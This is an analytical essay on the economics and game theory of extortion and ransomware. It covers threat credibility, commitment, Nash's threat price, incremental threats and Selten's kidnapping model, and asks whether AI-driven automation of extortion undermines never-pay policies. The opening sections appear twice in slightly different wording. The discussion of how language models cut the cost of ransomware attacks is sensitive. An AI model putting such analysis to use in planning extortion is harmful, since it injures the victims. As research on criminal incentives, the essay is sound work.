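# Extortion when threats are cheap to carry out, and whether never paying stays rational

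## What makes a threat credible, and how attention limited extortion

Extortion is the crime of getting money or something else of value from a person or organization by threatening harm. Examples include protection rackets and threats to release private photographs. UNODC's *Extortion* (2018), a United Nations teaching module, treats "blackmail" as an older word for the same crime. The best-known modern form of extortion is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can charge for unlocking them.

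Extortion used to take a lot of work because someone had to choose the victim, make the demand, argue over the price, and do the harm if the victim refused. Software now does part of that work, and AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) can do more of it. People have long assumed that many threats are bluffs and that victims should never pay, but both assumptions developed when extortionists were humans with limited time.

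### What counts as extortion

From here on, extortion means a demand backed by a harm that the threatener would inflict only to enforce the demand. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, a law review article on duress and blackmail, proposes testing whether a harm meets this key condition by asking whether the harmful act would have happened in a world where nobody could make the threat.

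- A warning tells people about a harm that would come anyway.
- A trade leaves both sides better off than if they had never dealt with each other, and a refusal puts both back where they started.
- A robbery takes property against the owner's will, while extortion gets the owner's consent by means of fear. (This is the wording of US federal law, which the Third Circuit's *Hobbs Act Extortion and Robbery (18 U.S.C. § 1951)*, a set of model jury instructions, reproduces.)

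The philosopher Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, distinguishes threats from warnings a little differently. A warning informs people about the game they are already playing, while a threat changes the game. "That bridge will break if you cross" is a warning. "I'll push you off if you cross" is usually a threat, although Schiller concedes that the distinction blurs if the speaker had firmly decided to push long before.

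Whether a demand is extortion or trade depends on the default, meaning what would have happened without the demand. According to the essay *extortion and trade negotiations*, extortion requires that the victim prefer the default to giving in and find the carried-out threat worse than the default. People often disagree about the default. When a company in a declining industry cuts pay, the union treats the old wage as the default, while management treats staying profitable as the default. The default is clear with ransomware, because without the attack the victim would have had working files and private records.

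### Why a costly threat can be empty

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) described extortionists' threats as having a built-in implausibility, because carrying out a threat normally hurts the threatener and gains them nothing. In an example from the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Suppose also that it costs Alice $100 to find Bob and make the demand, a cost the essay leaves out.

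In this game, Alice first threatens Bob or stays quiet. If she threatens him, Bob pays or refuses. If he refuses, Alice presses the button or drops the matter. Each row below shows one possible sequence of decisions and what each player gains or loses.

| Path | Alice | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice stays quiet | $0 | $0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob pays | +$900 | −$1,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses | −$600 | −$10,000 |
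| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice drops it | −$100 | $0 |

Game theorists solve a tree like this from the end backward. If Bob has refused, Alice loses $600 by carrying out the threat and $100 by dropping it, so she drops it. Bob can predict this, so he refuses. Alice can predict his refusal, so she never makes the threat and saves her $100.

In another pair of plans, Alice threatens and presses if refused, and Bob pays. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. But it is an equilibrium only because Bob pays and Alice never has to press. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules such cases out. It requires each player's plan to remain that player's best choice at every later point the game could reach, including points the plans would never lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives an example with the same structure, in which a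 buyer threatens to build a stinking sewage plant next door unless the neighbor sells. Building it would hurt the buyer too, so the neighbor should ignore the threat.

The quantities in this example recur in nearly every model of extortion, and they have fixed symbols from here on.

| Symbol | Meaning | Alice and Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k | Attack cost: what it costs the attacker to reach one victim and run the demand | $100 |
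| c | Execution cost: what it costs the threatener to carry out the threat after a refusal, net of any gain from doing so | $500 |
| D | Harm: the victim's loss if the threatener carries out the threat | $10,000 |
| R | Ransom: the sum demanded | $1,000 |
| p | Threat credibility: the probability that the harm follows a refusal | 0 |
| s | Promise credibility: the probability that payment really prevents the harm | 1 |

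### How a costly threat becomes credible

A threat is credible if the victim has reason to believe the threatener will carry it out after a refusal. Real extortionists sometimes carry out threats that seem to gain them nothing, and there are several ways to explain this without assuming they are stupid.

Most importantly, c is the net cost to Alice of pressing the button. If pressing it gave her a reputation that brought in $700 from later victims, c would be minus $200 and she would press it. Her threat would still be extortion by Elhauge's test, because a reputation for carrying out threats would be worth nothing in a world without threats. Pride can also make a threat credible, since a threatener who backs down loses face. A threatener can also do the harm a little at a time, so that each step costs little and makes the next one easier to believe.

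A threatener can also make a commitment, a step taken in advance that binds a party to an action it might later prefer not to take. In the land story, the buyer signs a contract to supply farmers with treated sewage, with an escape clause that applies only if he gets the neighbor's plot. He gains by giving up the option not to build, because the neighbor now knows he will have to build if she refuses. A commitment works only if the other party knows about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build an automatic doomsday machine but keep it secret, so it deters nobody.

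Even a small chance that the harm will follow can be enough to make a victim pay. If Bob refuses, his expected loss is p × D. If he pays, it is R + (1 − s) × D, because payment may fail to protect him. Looking only at this one demand, paying has the lower expected loss whenever R is less than (p + s − 1) × D. With s at 1, Bob does better to pay once p passes 10 percent. With s at 0.9, the threshold rises to 20 percent. In Elhauge's example, a gunman holds a gun to someone's head to get a signature. He gains nothing by pulling the trigger, but a 1 percent chance that he is deranged enough to do it will get most people to sign. This limits the backward reasoning above, which assumes that Bob is sure what Alice wants.

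The calculation also leaves out future demands. A victim who pays may attract more of them, from the same extortionist or from others, so giving in can cost a good deal more than R. This is the usual argument for a never-pay policy, a decision made in advance to refuse every extortion demand. Such a policy is a commitment, and it has the same weakness as Alice's threat. Once a credible threat has arrived and R is well below p × D, the victim would prefer to break the policy just this once.

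### What ransomware does to these quantities

Ransomware attacks differ in when the harm happens. In the original kind, the attacker encrypts the victim's files (scrambles them so that only someone with the key can read them) and sells the key. In data-only extortion, the attacker steals data and threatens to publish it, without encrypting the victim's systems. Double extortion combines the two. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) explains that stealing the data first keeps pressure on victims who can restore their files from backups.

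With encryption, the harm comes before the demand. If the victim refuses, the attacker only has to do nothing, so c is about zero and the victim has little reason to ask whether the threat is a bluff. The victim has to judge s, how likely the key is to arrive and work. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) covers 481 attacks on organizations, drawn from police and incident-response files. Of the 119 victims who paid, three never received a key and eight received one that at first failed or worked only in part. At least nine faced a further demand after paying, a practice known as re-extortion. So s seems to have been fairly high, though the researchers regard the key-failure figures as lower bounds.

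With stolen data, the attacker does have to act after a refusal, but posting files on a website takes little work. The value of s is again in doubt, because a victim cannot check that the attacker has deleted every copy. Some of the smaller threats that accompany a ransom demand are still cheap talk. Attackers often say the price will double after 48 hours, but Meurs and colleagues note that experienced negotiators know attackers rarely enforce this.

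So human-run ransomware gangs could already carry out threats cheaply (c was low), and most of their labor went into k.

### Where the human time went

An attacker's costs fall into three parts: reaching the victim, running the demand, and carrying out the threat. The first two make up k and the third is c. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) describes in unusual detail who did this work, based on more than 168,000 leaked internal messages from Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups of 2020 and 2021.

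Some people specialized in breaking into networks or buying access from others who had. Developers and system administrators maintained the software and servers. Affiliates, who worked on commission, chose the targets, launched the ransomware and negotiated with victims. The core group processed payments and ran the public leak site, where it posted details of victims who missed the deadline. Managers handled hiring and payroll. Using Bitcoin records, Gray and colleagues identified $31.2 million of expenses, at least $21.9 million of it salary, and traced $104.4 million in ransoms to Conti and its predecessor. The difference is not profit, because affiliates took a large share of the ransoms, most commonly 80 percent where the split was visible.

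Negotiation is the hardest part of extortion to carry out with many victims at once. Meurs and colleagues argue that it takes attackers' time and expertise, and keeps them from extorting other victims in the meantime. Human working time therefore limits how many victims an extortionist can handle, a limit called the attention bottleneck. They predict that this will split the market, with low fixed prices for automated attacks, and high opening demands followed by haggling for victims who can afford to pay more.

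The history roughly fits the prediction. Until around 2016 ransomware mostly made fixed demands, and an early tracing study cited in the paper found about $16 million in payments from 19,750 potential victims, or some $850 each. In the paper's own 481 cases, low fixed demands without negotiation had low payment rates, especially below €10,000. Contrary to the prediction, attackers were no more likely to open negotiations with high-revenue victims than with others, perhaps because they learn a victim's revenue only after negotiations begin.

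Attention does seem to pay, at least on the surface. Meurs and colleagues also examined 237 published negotiation transcripts from 23 groups:

| Messages exchanged | Transcripts | Victims who paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 | 43 | 0% |
| 11–25 | 44 | 4.5% |
| 26–50 | 65 | 20.0% |
| 51–100 | 63 | 44.4% |
| More than 100 | 22 | 45.5% |

I would not read this as showing that another fifty messages would bring in another payment.

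## What makes a threat credible, and how attention limited extortion

Extortion is the crime of getting money or something else of value from a person or organization by threatening harm. Examples include protection rackets and threats to release private photographs. UNODC's *Extortion* (2018), a United Nations teaching module, describes "blackmail" as an older word for the same crime. The best-known modern form of extortion is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can charge for unlocking them.

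Extortion used to take a lot of work because someone had to choose the victim, make the demand, negotiate the price, and carry out the threat if the victim refused. Software now does part of that work, and AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) can do more of it. The familiar advice to call the bluff and never to pay developed in response to human extortionists with limited time.

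### What counts as extortion

Extortion here means a demand backed by a harm that the threatener would inflict only to enforce the demand. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, a law review article on duress and blackmail, Elhauge (2016) proposes testing for this by asking whether the harmful act would have happened if nobody could make the threat.

- A warning tells people about a harm that would come anyway.
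- A trade leaves both sides better off than if they had never dealt with each other, and a refusal puts both back where they started.
- A robbery takes property against the owner's will, while extortion gets the owner's consent by means of fear. (This is the wording of US federal law, which appears in the Third Circuit's *Hobbs Act Extortion and Robbery (18 U.S.C. § 1951)*, a set of model jury instructions.)

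In *Is that a threat?*, the philosopher Schiller distinguishes warnings, which give people information about the game they are already playing, from threats, which change the game. "That bridge will break if you cross" is a warning. "I'll push you off if you cross" is usually a threat, although Schiller concedes that the distinction is less clear if the speaker had decided to push long before saying so.

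The line between extortion and trade depends on the default, meaning what would have happened without the demand. The essay *extortion and trade negotiations* says that in extortion the victim must prefer the default both to giving in and to the threatened harm. People often disagree about the default. When a company in a declining industry cuts pay, the union sees the default as the old wage, while management sees it as staying profitable. The default is clear in ransomware, because without the attack the victim would have had working files and private records.

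### Why a costly threat can be empty

The strategist Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observed that threats have a "built-in implausibility" because carrying one out normally leaves the threatener worse off. In an example from the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Suppose also, though the essay doesn't include this, that it costs Alice $100 to find Bob and make the demand.

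Alice first threatens or stays quiet. If she threatens, Bob pays or refuses. If he refuses, Alice presses the button or drops the matter. Each row below shows one possible outcome, with each player's gain or loss.

| Path | Alice | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice stays quiet | $0 | $0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob pays | +$900 | −$1,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses | −$600 | −$10,000 |
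| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice drops it | −$100 | $0 |

Game theorists solve a tree like this from the end backward. If Bob has refused, Alice loses $600 by carrying out the threat and $100 by dropping it, so she drops it. Bob can predict this, so he refuses. Alice can predict his refusal, so she doesn't make the threat and saves her $100.

In another pair of plans, Alice plans to threaten Bob and to carry out the threat if he refuses, and Bob plans to pay. This is a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome, because neither can gain by changing plans alone. But it is stable only because Alice never has to carry out her threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such cases by requiring that each player's plan remain that player's best choice at every later point the game could reach, including points the plans would never lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's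 *Game Theory* gives an example with the same structure, in which a buyer threatens to build a stinking sewage plant next door unless the neighbor sells. Building it would hurt the buyer too, so the neighbor should ignore him.

The quantities in this example recur throughout the theory of extortion, and each has a symbol.

| Symbol | Meaning | Alice and Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k | Attack cost: what it costs the attacker to reach one victim and run the demand | $100 |
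| c | Execution cost: what it costs the threatener to carry out the threat after a refusal, net of any gain from doing so | $500 |
| D | Harm: the victim's loss if the threatener carries out the threat | $10,000 |
| R | Ransom: the sum demanded | $1,000 |
| p | Threat credibility: the probability that the harm follows a refusal | 0 |
| s | Promise credibility: the probability that payment really prevents the harm | 1 |

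### How a costly threat becomes credible

A threat is credible when the victim has reason to believe the threatener will carry it out after a refusal. Extortionists sometimes carry out threats that seem to bring them nothing, and there are several ways to explain this without assuming they are foolish.

The most important point is that c is Alice's net cost of pressing the button. If pressing it gave her a reputation that brought in $700 from later victims, c would be minus $200 and she would press it. Her threat would still be extortion by Elhauge's test, because in a world without threats a reputation for carrying them out would be worth nothing. Pride can lower c too, since a threatener who backs down loses face. A threatener can also do the harm a little at a time, so that each step costs little and makes the next one easier to believe.

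Or the threatener can make a commitment, a step that binds a party in advance to an action it might later prefer not to take. In the land story, the buyer signs a contract to supply farmers with treated sewage, with an escape clause that applies only if he gets the neighbor's plot. The neighbor knows that refusing will now force the buyer to build, so the buyer gains by giving up the option not to build. A commitment has to be visible to work, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build an automatic doomsday machine but keep it secret, so it deters nobody.

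For a single demand, paying can make sense even when the victim thinks the threat probably won't be carried out. If Bob refuses, his expected loss is p × D. If he pays, it is R + (1 − s) × D, where the second term is the expected loss from payment failing to protect him. Paying is therefore cheaper whenever R is less than (p + s − 1) × D. With s at 1, Bob does better to pay once p passes 10 percent. With s at 0.9, the threshold rises to 20 percent. In Elhauge's example of a gun to the head, the gunman gains nothing by pulling the trigger, but most people will sign if there is a 1 percent chance that he is deranged enough to do it. Such doubt limits the backward reasoning above, which assumes that Bob is sure what Alice wants.

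The calculation also leaves out how paying affects the victim's future. Paying may attract more demands, so giving in can cost the victim much more than R. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives this as a possible reason why so many people feel strongly that one should not give in. It is also the usual argument for a never-pay policy, a decision, made before any threat arrives, to refuse every extortion demand. Such a policy is a commitment, and it has the same weakness as Alice's threat. Once a credible threat has arrived and R is well below p × D, the victim would prefer to break the policy just this once.

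### What ransomware does to these quantities

Kinds of ransomware differ in when the harm happens. In the original kind, the attacker encrypts the victim's files so that only someone with the key can read them, then sells the key. In data-only extortion, the attacker steals data and threatens to publish it, without encrypting the victim's systems. Double extortion combines the two. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) explains that stealing the data first keeps up the pressure on victims who can restore their files from backups.

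With encryption, the harm comes before the demand. If the victim refuses, the attacker can simply do nothing, so c is about zero and there is little point in asking whether the threat is a bluff. The victim has to judge s, whether the key will arrive and work. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) reports on 481 attacks on organizations, drawn from police and incident-response files. Of the 119 victims who paid, three never received a key and eight received one that at first failed or worked only in part. At least nine faced a further demand after paying, known as re-extortion. So s seems to have been fairly high, though the researchers regard the number of key failures as a lower bound.

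With stolen data, the attacker does have to act after a refusal, but posting files on a website takes little work. Again, s is in doubt, because a victim cannot check that the attacker has deleted every copy. Some of the smaller threats around a ransom are still empty. According to industry lore, the price doubles after 48 hours, but Meurs and colleagues note that experienced negotiators know attackers rarely enforce this.

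So cheap execution is not new in ransomware. Human-run gangs already had a low c, and most of their labor went into k.

### Where the human time went

An attacker's costs of reaching the victim and running the demand together make up k, and the cost of carrying out the threat is c. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) studies the people who did this work through more than 168,000 leaked internal messages from Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups of 2020 and 2021.

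In groups of this type, some people specialized in getting into networks or selling access to others. Developers and system administrators kept the software and servers running. Affiliates, who worked on commission, chose the targets, launched the ransomware and negotiated with each victim. The core group processed the payments and ran the public leak site, where it posted details of victims who missed the deadline. Managers dealt with hiring and payroll. Gray and colleagues used Bitcoin records to identify $31.2 million of expenses at Conti, including at least $21.9 million in salaries. They also traced $104.4 million in ransoms to Conti and its predecessor. The difference between the ransoms and expenses is not profit, because affiliates took a large share, most commonly 80 percent at Conti where the split was visible.

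Meurs and colleagues argue that negotiating takes attackers time and expertise, and keeps them from extorting other victims in the meantime. The attention bottleneck is this limit that human working time sets on how many victims an extortionist can handle. They predict that the market will split as a result, with attackers setting low fixed prices in automated attacks, but opening with high demands and then haggling when they expect a much larger ransom.

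The history roughly fits. Until around 2016 ransomware mostly made fixed demands, and one tracing study they cite found about $16 million in payments from 19,750 potential victims, or about $850 each. In their own 481 cases, low fixed demands without negotiation had low payment rates, especially below €10,000. But they found no evidence that attackers were more willing to negotiate with high-revenue victims, which goes against the prediction, perhaps because attackers learn a victim's revenue only after negotiations begin.

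Attention does seem to pay, at least on the surface. Meurs and colleagues also examined 237 published negotiation transcripts from 23 groups:

| Messages exchanged | Transcripts | Victims who paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 | 43 | 0% |
| 11–25 | 44 | 4.5% |
| 26–50 | 65 | 20.0% |
| 51–100 | 63 | 44.4% |
| More than 100 | 22 | 45.5% |

Fifty more messages would not necessarily bring in another payment, since victims who mean to pay have a reason to keep writing. In the police and incident-response cases, negotiations that lasted more days were less likely to end in payment.

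### Which of these costs automation cuts

Much of this negotiating is repetitive. Castaño and colleagues used a leaked database from LockBit, another large ransomware group, containing 208 negotiation chats from about nineteen weeks. In many of them the victim never replied. The 51 chats they analyzed followed a stable script.

Language models can take over much of the work in an extortion attack. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), people traditionally ran each step over days or weeks, but in more recent cases models have interpreted stolen data, helped to profile victims and written the demands, while people kept the high-level decisions. The research prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) needed about $0.70 of model use for a complete run, and the paper argues that costs this low make small victims worth attacking. That figure covers only the model. A gang would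 still have to turn ransoms into spendable money, which exposes it to tracing. Gray and colleagues found that two exchanges accounted for over 90 percent of the identified payments to Conti.

Automation probably affects R much less. Experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) largely agreed that a victim's finances, backups and insurance limit the ransom more than the attacker's skill does, and they expected only modest gains from AI assistance. Automation can lower c most where doing the harm required individual attention, as when someone had to search one person's private records for the damaging item and send it to the right people. The risk of prison is also part of c, and software doesn't obviously reduce it.

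Making a threat cheaper to carry out does not by itself make it credible. In Alice and Bob's game, if c falls from $500 to $1, Alice still loses a dollar by pressing the button, so she has no reason to press it. But with c that small, a gain in reputation worth more than a dollar would be enough to make her press it.

The case for never paying depends partly on attackers having better uses for their time than threatening people who won't pay. If k falls to almost nothing, attackers may not bother to find out who those people are, so someone who has sworn never to pay could be threatened anyway.

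## Models of a single threat

Alice's threat against Bob failed because she had no reason to press the button once he had refused. Economists have changed that game in two ways. Some let the threatener commit beforehand to carrying out the threat, and ask how large a payment it then brings in. Others allow no commitment, and ask whether the threatener can still earn anything. The results of the two approaches differ most for threats that cost almost nothing to carry out, which software makes common. The models below all have one attacker and one victim, and the attacker has already spent k.

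### When the threatener can bind itself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, treats bargaining power as the power to bind oneself. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

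The same method works for threats. Schelling's threatener can sign a contract, as the buyer in the sewage-plant story did, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. A program that does the harm unless payment arrives is such an agent (decision theorists discuss it as "mechanical blackmail"). If the contract is with a third party, the victim can pay that party to release the threatener, so the contract binds better if the third party is hard to reach.

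Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit as the house buyer did, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear irrational. Ellsberg adds that the threatener can also actually be irrational, and gives Hitler as the example. Binding and forfeits change what the threatener will want to do after a refusal, while uncertainty and apparent irrationality change only what the victim believes.

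Victims can use similar devices. Schelling suggests that they insure themselves against the harm, make themselves impossible to reach, or show that they are too stubborn to listen. A kidnapper who cannot contact the family cannot collect a ransom, and Schelling offers, as a "perhaps impractical suggestion", a law confining a hostage's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping happens. But these devices work only if the victim uses them before the threatener commits himself. An attacker who starts an automated extortion program before looking at who the victims are has committed first, so a victim's stubbornness only ensures that the harm happens.

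### Nash's price for a threat

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extends Nash's earlier theory of bargaining to cover how much Alice can get if she really can bind herself to a threat. Each player first fixes a threat, which is what that player will do if they fail to agree, and then they bargain knowing that both threats are binding. An earlier version, Nash (1950), explains that one can reach the solution either from axioms about what a reasonable bargain should look like or from a model of the negotiation itself. When the players can pay each other in money, the solution is the payment that maximizes the product of their gains, with each player's gain measured from what that player would get if both carried out their threats.

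Say Bob pays T. If they fail to agree, Alice presses the button, which costs her c and costs Bob D. By agreeing, Alice therefore gains T + c and Bob gains D − T. The product is

(T + c) × (D − T)

and its slope with respect to T is D − c − 2T. Setting this to zero gives

T = (D − c) / 2

With D at $10,000 and c at $500, Bob pays $4,750. Alice and Bob are then each $5,250 better off than if she had pressed the button, so they share equally the $10,500 that pressing it would have destroyed.

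If software reduced the execution cost c to zero, Bob would pay $5,000. That is only $250, or about 5 percent, more than before, because each dollar cut from c raises the payment by 50 cents. An attacker who can already commit to carrying out a threat therefore gains little from cheaper execution, at least when the harm is much larger than the cost of causing it.

A counterthreat can reduce the payment. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob has a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If both press, Alice loses $2,500 and Bob loses $11,000 (the example lets him go into debt). Nash's formula then gives a payment of $4,250, so having the button saves Bob $500 even though pressing it would hurt him.

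The essay *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* approaches the same question with rules of thumb. It suggests that extortion works well only if the threatener stands to gain more than he could lose (R > c), paying costs the victim less than half of the harm (R < D/2), and the threat hurts the victim more than the threatener (D > c). The third condition follows from the first two. When c is close to zero, the only remaining condition is that R be below D/2, which Nash's price always satisfies.

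### When nobody can commit

Nash's formula assumes that the threatener can commit to carrying out the threat after a refusal, which Alice could not do. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) drops this assumption. Its threatener also cannot commit to holding back after a payment, and can carry out the threat only once.

A set of lecture slides, *Schelling on bargaining* (2005), solves a game of this type step by step. In each of several periods, Bob pays something or nothing, and then Alice either waits or presses the button, which ends the game. The result depends on whether pressing costs Alice money or earns her some.

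If pressing costs Alice money, her threat earns her nothing. In the last period she will not press, whatever Bob has paid, so Bob pays nothing. Both know this in the period before, so he pays nothing then either, and so on back to the start. Alice does no better if the game can go on forever. Pressing ends the game, so no later payment can make up for its cost, and after any refusal she does better to do nothing. This is true whether the cost c is $500 or $1.

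If pressing earns Alice money, her threat is credible but may still fail. Suppose she gets $1,000 for pressing, so that c is −$1,000. In the last period she presses whether or not Bob has paid, because she keeps any payment either way. Bob expects this, so he doesn't pay. In the period before, Alice gains nothing by waiting, so she presses then. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so in the first period Bob pays nothing and Alice presses at once. She ends up with $1,000 and he loses $10,000, although both would have been better off if he had paid her $3,000 and she had not pressed. The threat fails because Bob can't trust Alice not to press after he pays.

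If the game has no last period, payment becomes possible. Suppose that a dollar next month is worth 99 cents today. Bob can then pay a fixed sum every month in equilibrium, anywhere from about $10 to $100. (The exact lower limit depends on whether Alice decides before or after that month's payment.) At the lower limit, the payments are worth about $1,000 to Alice, as much as pressing the button, and at the upper limit they cost Bob $10,000, as much as losing everything. Bob keeps paying because a missed payment would convince Alice that he had stopped for good, and she would press. Alice keeps waiting because she expects more money. Bob paying nothing and Alice pressing immediately is also still an equilibrium, and the model doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs.

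In this model, a victim who pays is safe only because the attacker expects further payments, so a single lump sum gives no protection. Schwarz and Sonin (2004) generalize the result in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* and point out that medieval cities often bought peace from stronger neighbors with annual payments. They mention one possible exception, a legend in which the Romans gave Attila the Hun all of Rome's gold, which left him with less reason to conquer the city.

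Payments can also make the attacker stronger, in which case the installments have to grow. Schwarz and Sonin show that growing payments can still prevent an attack if both sides care only about expected amounts of money. But if both are averse to risk, the victim may prefer suffering the harm now to making ever larger payments.

Under Elhauge's test, Alice's demand is extortion only if the $1,000 depends on her ability to make threats, but the arithmetic is the same whether or not it is extortion.

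### The knife-edge at zero cost

Putting the two approaches side by side shows how differently they treat a small change in c. D is $10,000 throughout.

| c | Price if both can commit (Nash) | Outcome if nobody can commit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | $4,750 | Bob pays nothing, Alice doesn't press |
| $1 | $4,999.50 | Bob pays nothing, Alice doesn't press |
| $0 | $5,000 | Bob may pay anything from nothing to $10,000 |
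| −$1 | $5,000.50 | Bob pays nothing and Alice presses, unless the game has no last period, when he may instead pay a stream worth up to $10,000 |

Nash's price barely changes as c, Alice's cost of pressing, passes through zero. Without commitment, the outcome changes sharply there. When c is exactly zero, Alice is indifferent between pressing and not pressing, so Bob's choice depends on what he expects her to do. He will pay if he expects her to press only after a refusal, but not if he expects her never to press. Either expectation is consistent with her indifference.

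No real attacker has a cost c of exactly zero for carrying out a threat. But when c is within a few dollars of zero, a little spite or a small payment for stolen data is enough to make the threat credible. A negative c doesn't guarantee the attacker a ransom, because an attacker who profits from doing the harm has a reason to do it even after being paid.

### Threats in small steps

Schelling also discussed carrying out a threat a little at a time.

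Schwarz and Sonin illustrate this with the Chevalier d'Eon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London who had fallen out with his ambassador and been told to come home. He had copies of secret letters about Louis XV's preparations for invading Britain, and he threatened to reveal them unless the king gave him money and let him stay in England. The French court thought the demand ridiculous, because publishing everything would have made d'Eon a hated traitor in both countries. He then published a pamphlet with a few small extracts and vague hints that there was more. France let him stay and paid him an allowance.

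In the formal version, the threatener can take a visible action that causes the disaster with some probability below one. For example, Alice might have a device that, each time she uses it, has a 10 percent chance of wiping out Bob's money and costing her the usual $500. Bob has been sending her a stream of payments worth $1,000 in total, and now he stops.

- If Alice uses the device, she loses $50 on average. She also has a 90 percent chance that the game continues and Bob resumes paying, which is worth $900.
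- If she lets the refusal pass, Bob concludes that she will let the next one pass too, and she gets nothing more.

If Bob stops paying, she uses the device. He can work this out, so he keeps paying and she never has to use it. She had no reason to press the ordinary button, because pressing it cost her $500 for certain and ended the game. With the device, she would still punish Bob even if the disaster cost her $5,000, since 10 percent of that is $500, which is less than $900. Schwarz and Sonin prove that a threatener with a device like this can get almost everything the victim would pay to avoid the disaster, even though the disaster hurts both of them.

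This result has two weaknesses. It shows only that such an equilibrium exists, and there is also one in which the victim pays nothing. It also requires a threat that never runs out. Schwarz and Sonin note that a blackmailer who can do harm only a fixed number of times gets nothing, because carrying out the last harm can't bring future payments, so neither can carrying out the one before it, and so on. Strictly, someone holding fifty stolen documents is in this position. I doubt many victims would reason backward through fifty documents, and d'Eon's victim did not.

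Steps can help in another way, which legal scholars worked out for lawsuits. Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, asks how a plaintiff can get a settlement from a suit that would cost more than it could win. His example, as Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, set it out, has an expected judgment of 100 and legal costs of 140 for each side. If the plaintiff had to spend the 140 all at once, nobody would believe the threat to sue. But suppose that the costs come in two stages of 70:

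1. Once the plaintiff has spent the first 70, going on costs another 70 and wins 100. The threat to go on is now credible. The plaintiff would accept anything above 30, and the defendant would pay up to 170, the judgment plus another 70 in costs.
2. Bebchuk assumes that each side is equally likely to make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, so on average they settle at 100.
3. Spending the first 70 to reach a settlement of 100 is worthwhile, so the threat to start is credible too, and the defendant settles before the suit begins.

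In *On Divisibility and Credibility*, from later the same year, Bebchuk argues that dividing the costs more finely can help the plaintiff and never hurts.

Schwartz and Wickelgren reject the second step. In a real negotiation, the defendant can respond to any offer by repeatedly counteroffering 30 (or 31, to break the tie). The plaintiff then gains nothing by continuing the suit and has no other way to put pressure on the defendant. The settlement after the first stage is therefore about 30, which isn't worth spending 70 to reach, so the original threat isn't credible. Their argument applies to extortion only when the victim can make counteroffers and the attacker can consider them. If a program either takes the payment or does the harm, with no way to reply, Bebchuk's final offer fits reasonably well. Here, automation may strengthen an attacker by preventing it from negotiating.

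In ransomware, the attacker has usually done most of the work before making the demand, so only the remaining work matters at that point. Threats like d'Eon's, carried out by releasing material piece by piece, used to require someone's attention at every step. If software can choose and release each piece, small steps also take little effort, and they may be where easier execution helps an attacker most.

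### A kidnapper who might be irrational

All of the threateners so far do whatever pays best at each moment. In 1976 the game theorist Reinhard Selten built a model of kidnapping in which that is not quite true. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate and extend it. The kidnapper demands R. The family offers some amount x, between zero and R. The kidnapper then either accepts and releases the hostage or, with some probability, kills the hostage in anger even though it gains him nothing. Selten sets this probability at

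a × (1 − x/R)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. A family that offers the full ransom faces no risk of this kind, and a family that offers nothing faces a risk of a. The police catch the kidnapper with probability q, and if they do so after a release, the family gets its money back.

A kidnapper who stays calm never kills the hostage, because release brings him the offer and killing brings a heavier loss if the police catch him. The whole threat therefore rests on a. Writing D for the family's loss if the hostage dies, the highest demand that the family will meet in full is

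R* = a × D / ((1 + a) × (1 − q))

and this is also the kidnapper's best demand. Take D as $10,000 again, for comparison with Alice and Bob, with q at zero and a at 0.2. The best demand is about $1,667. If he asks for $2,000 instead, the family's best response is to offer only $1,000, and the hostage has a 10 percent chance of dying. If he asks for $2,500 or more, the family offers nothing. Greed costs the kidnapper money and makes the death more likely.

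A kidnapper with a larger a can ask for more. The best demand is $3,333 when a is 0.5 and approaches $5,000 as a approaches 1. That limit equals Nash's price when c is zero. I wouldn't make much of the match, but it means that a reputation for an uncontrollable temper can be nearly as valuable in this game as a binding commitment.

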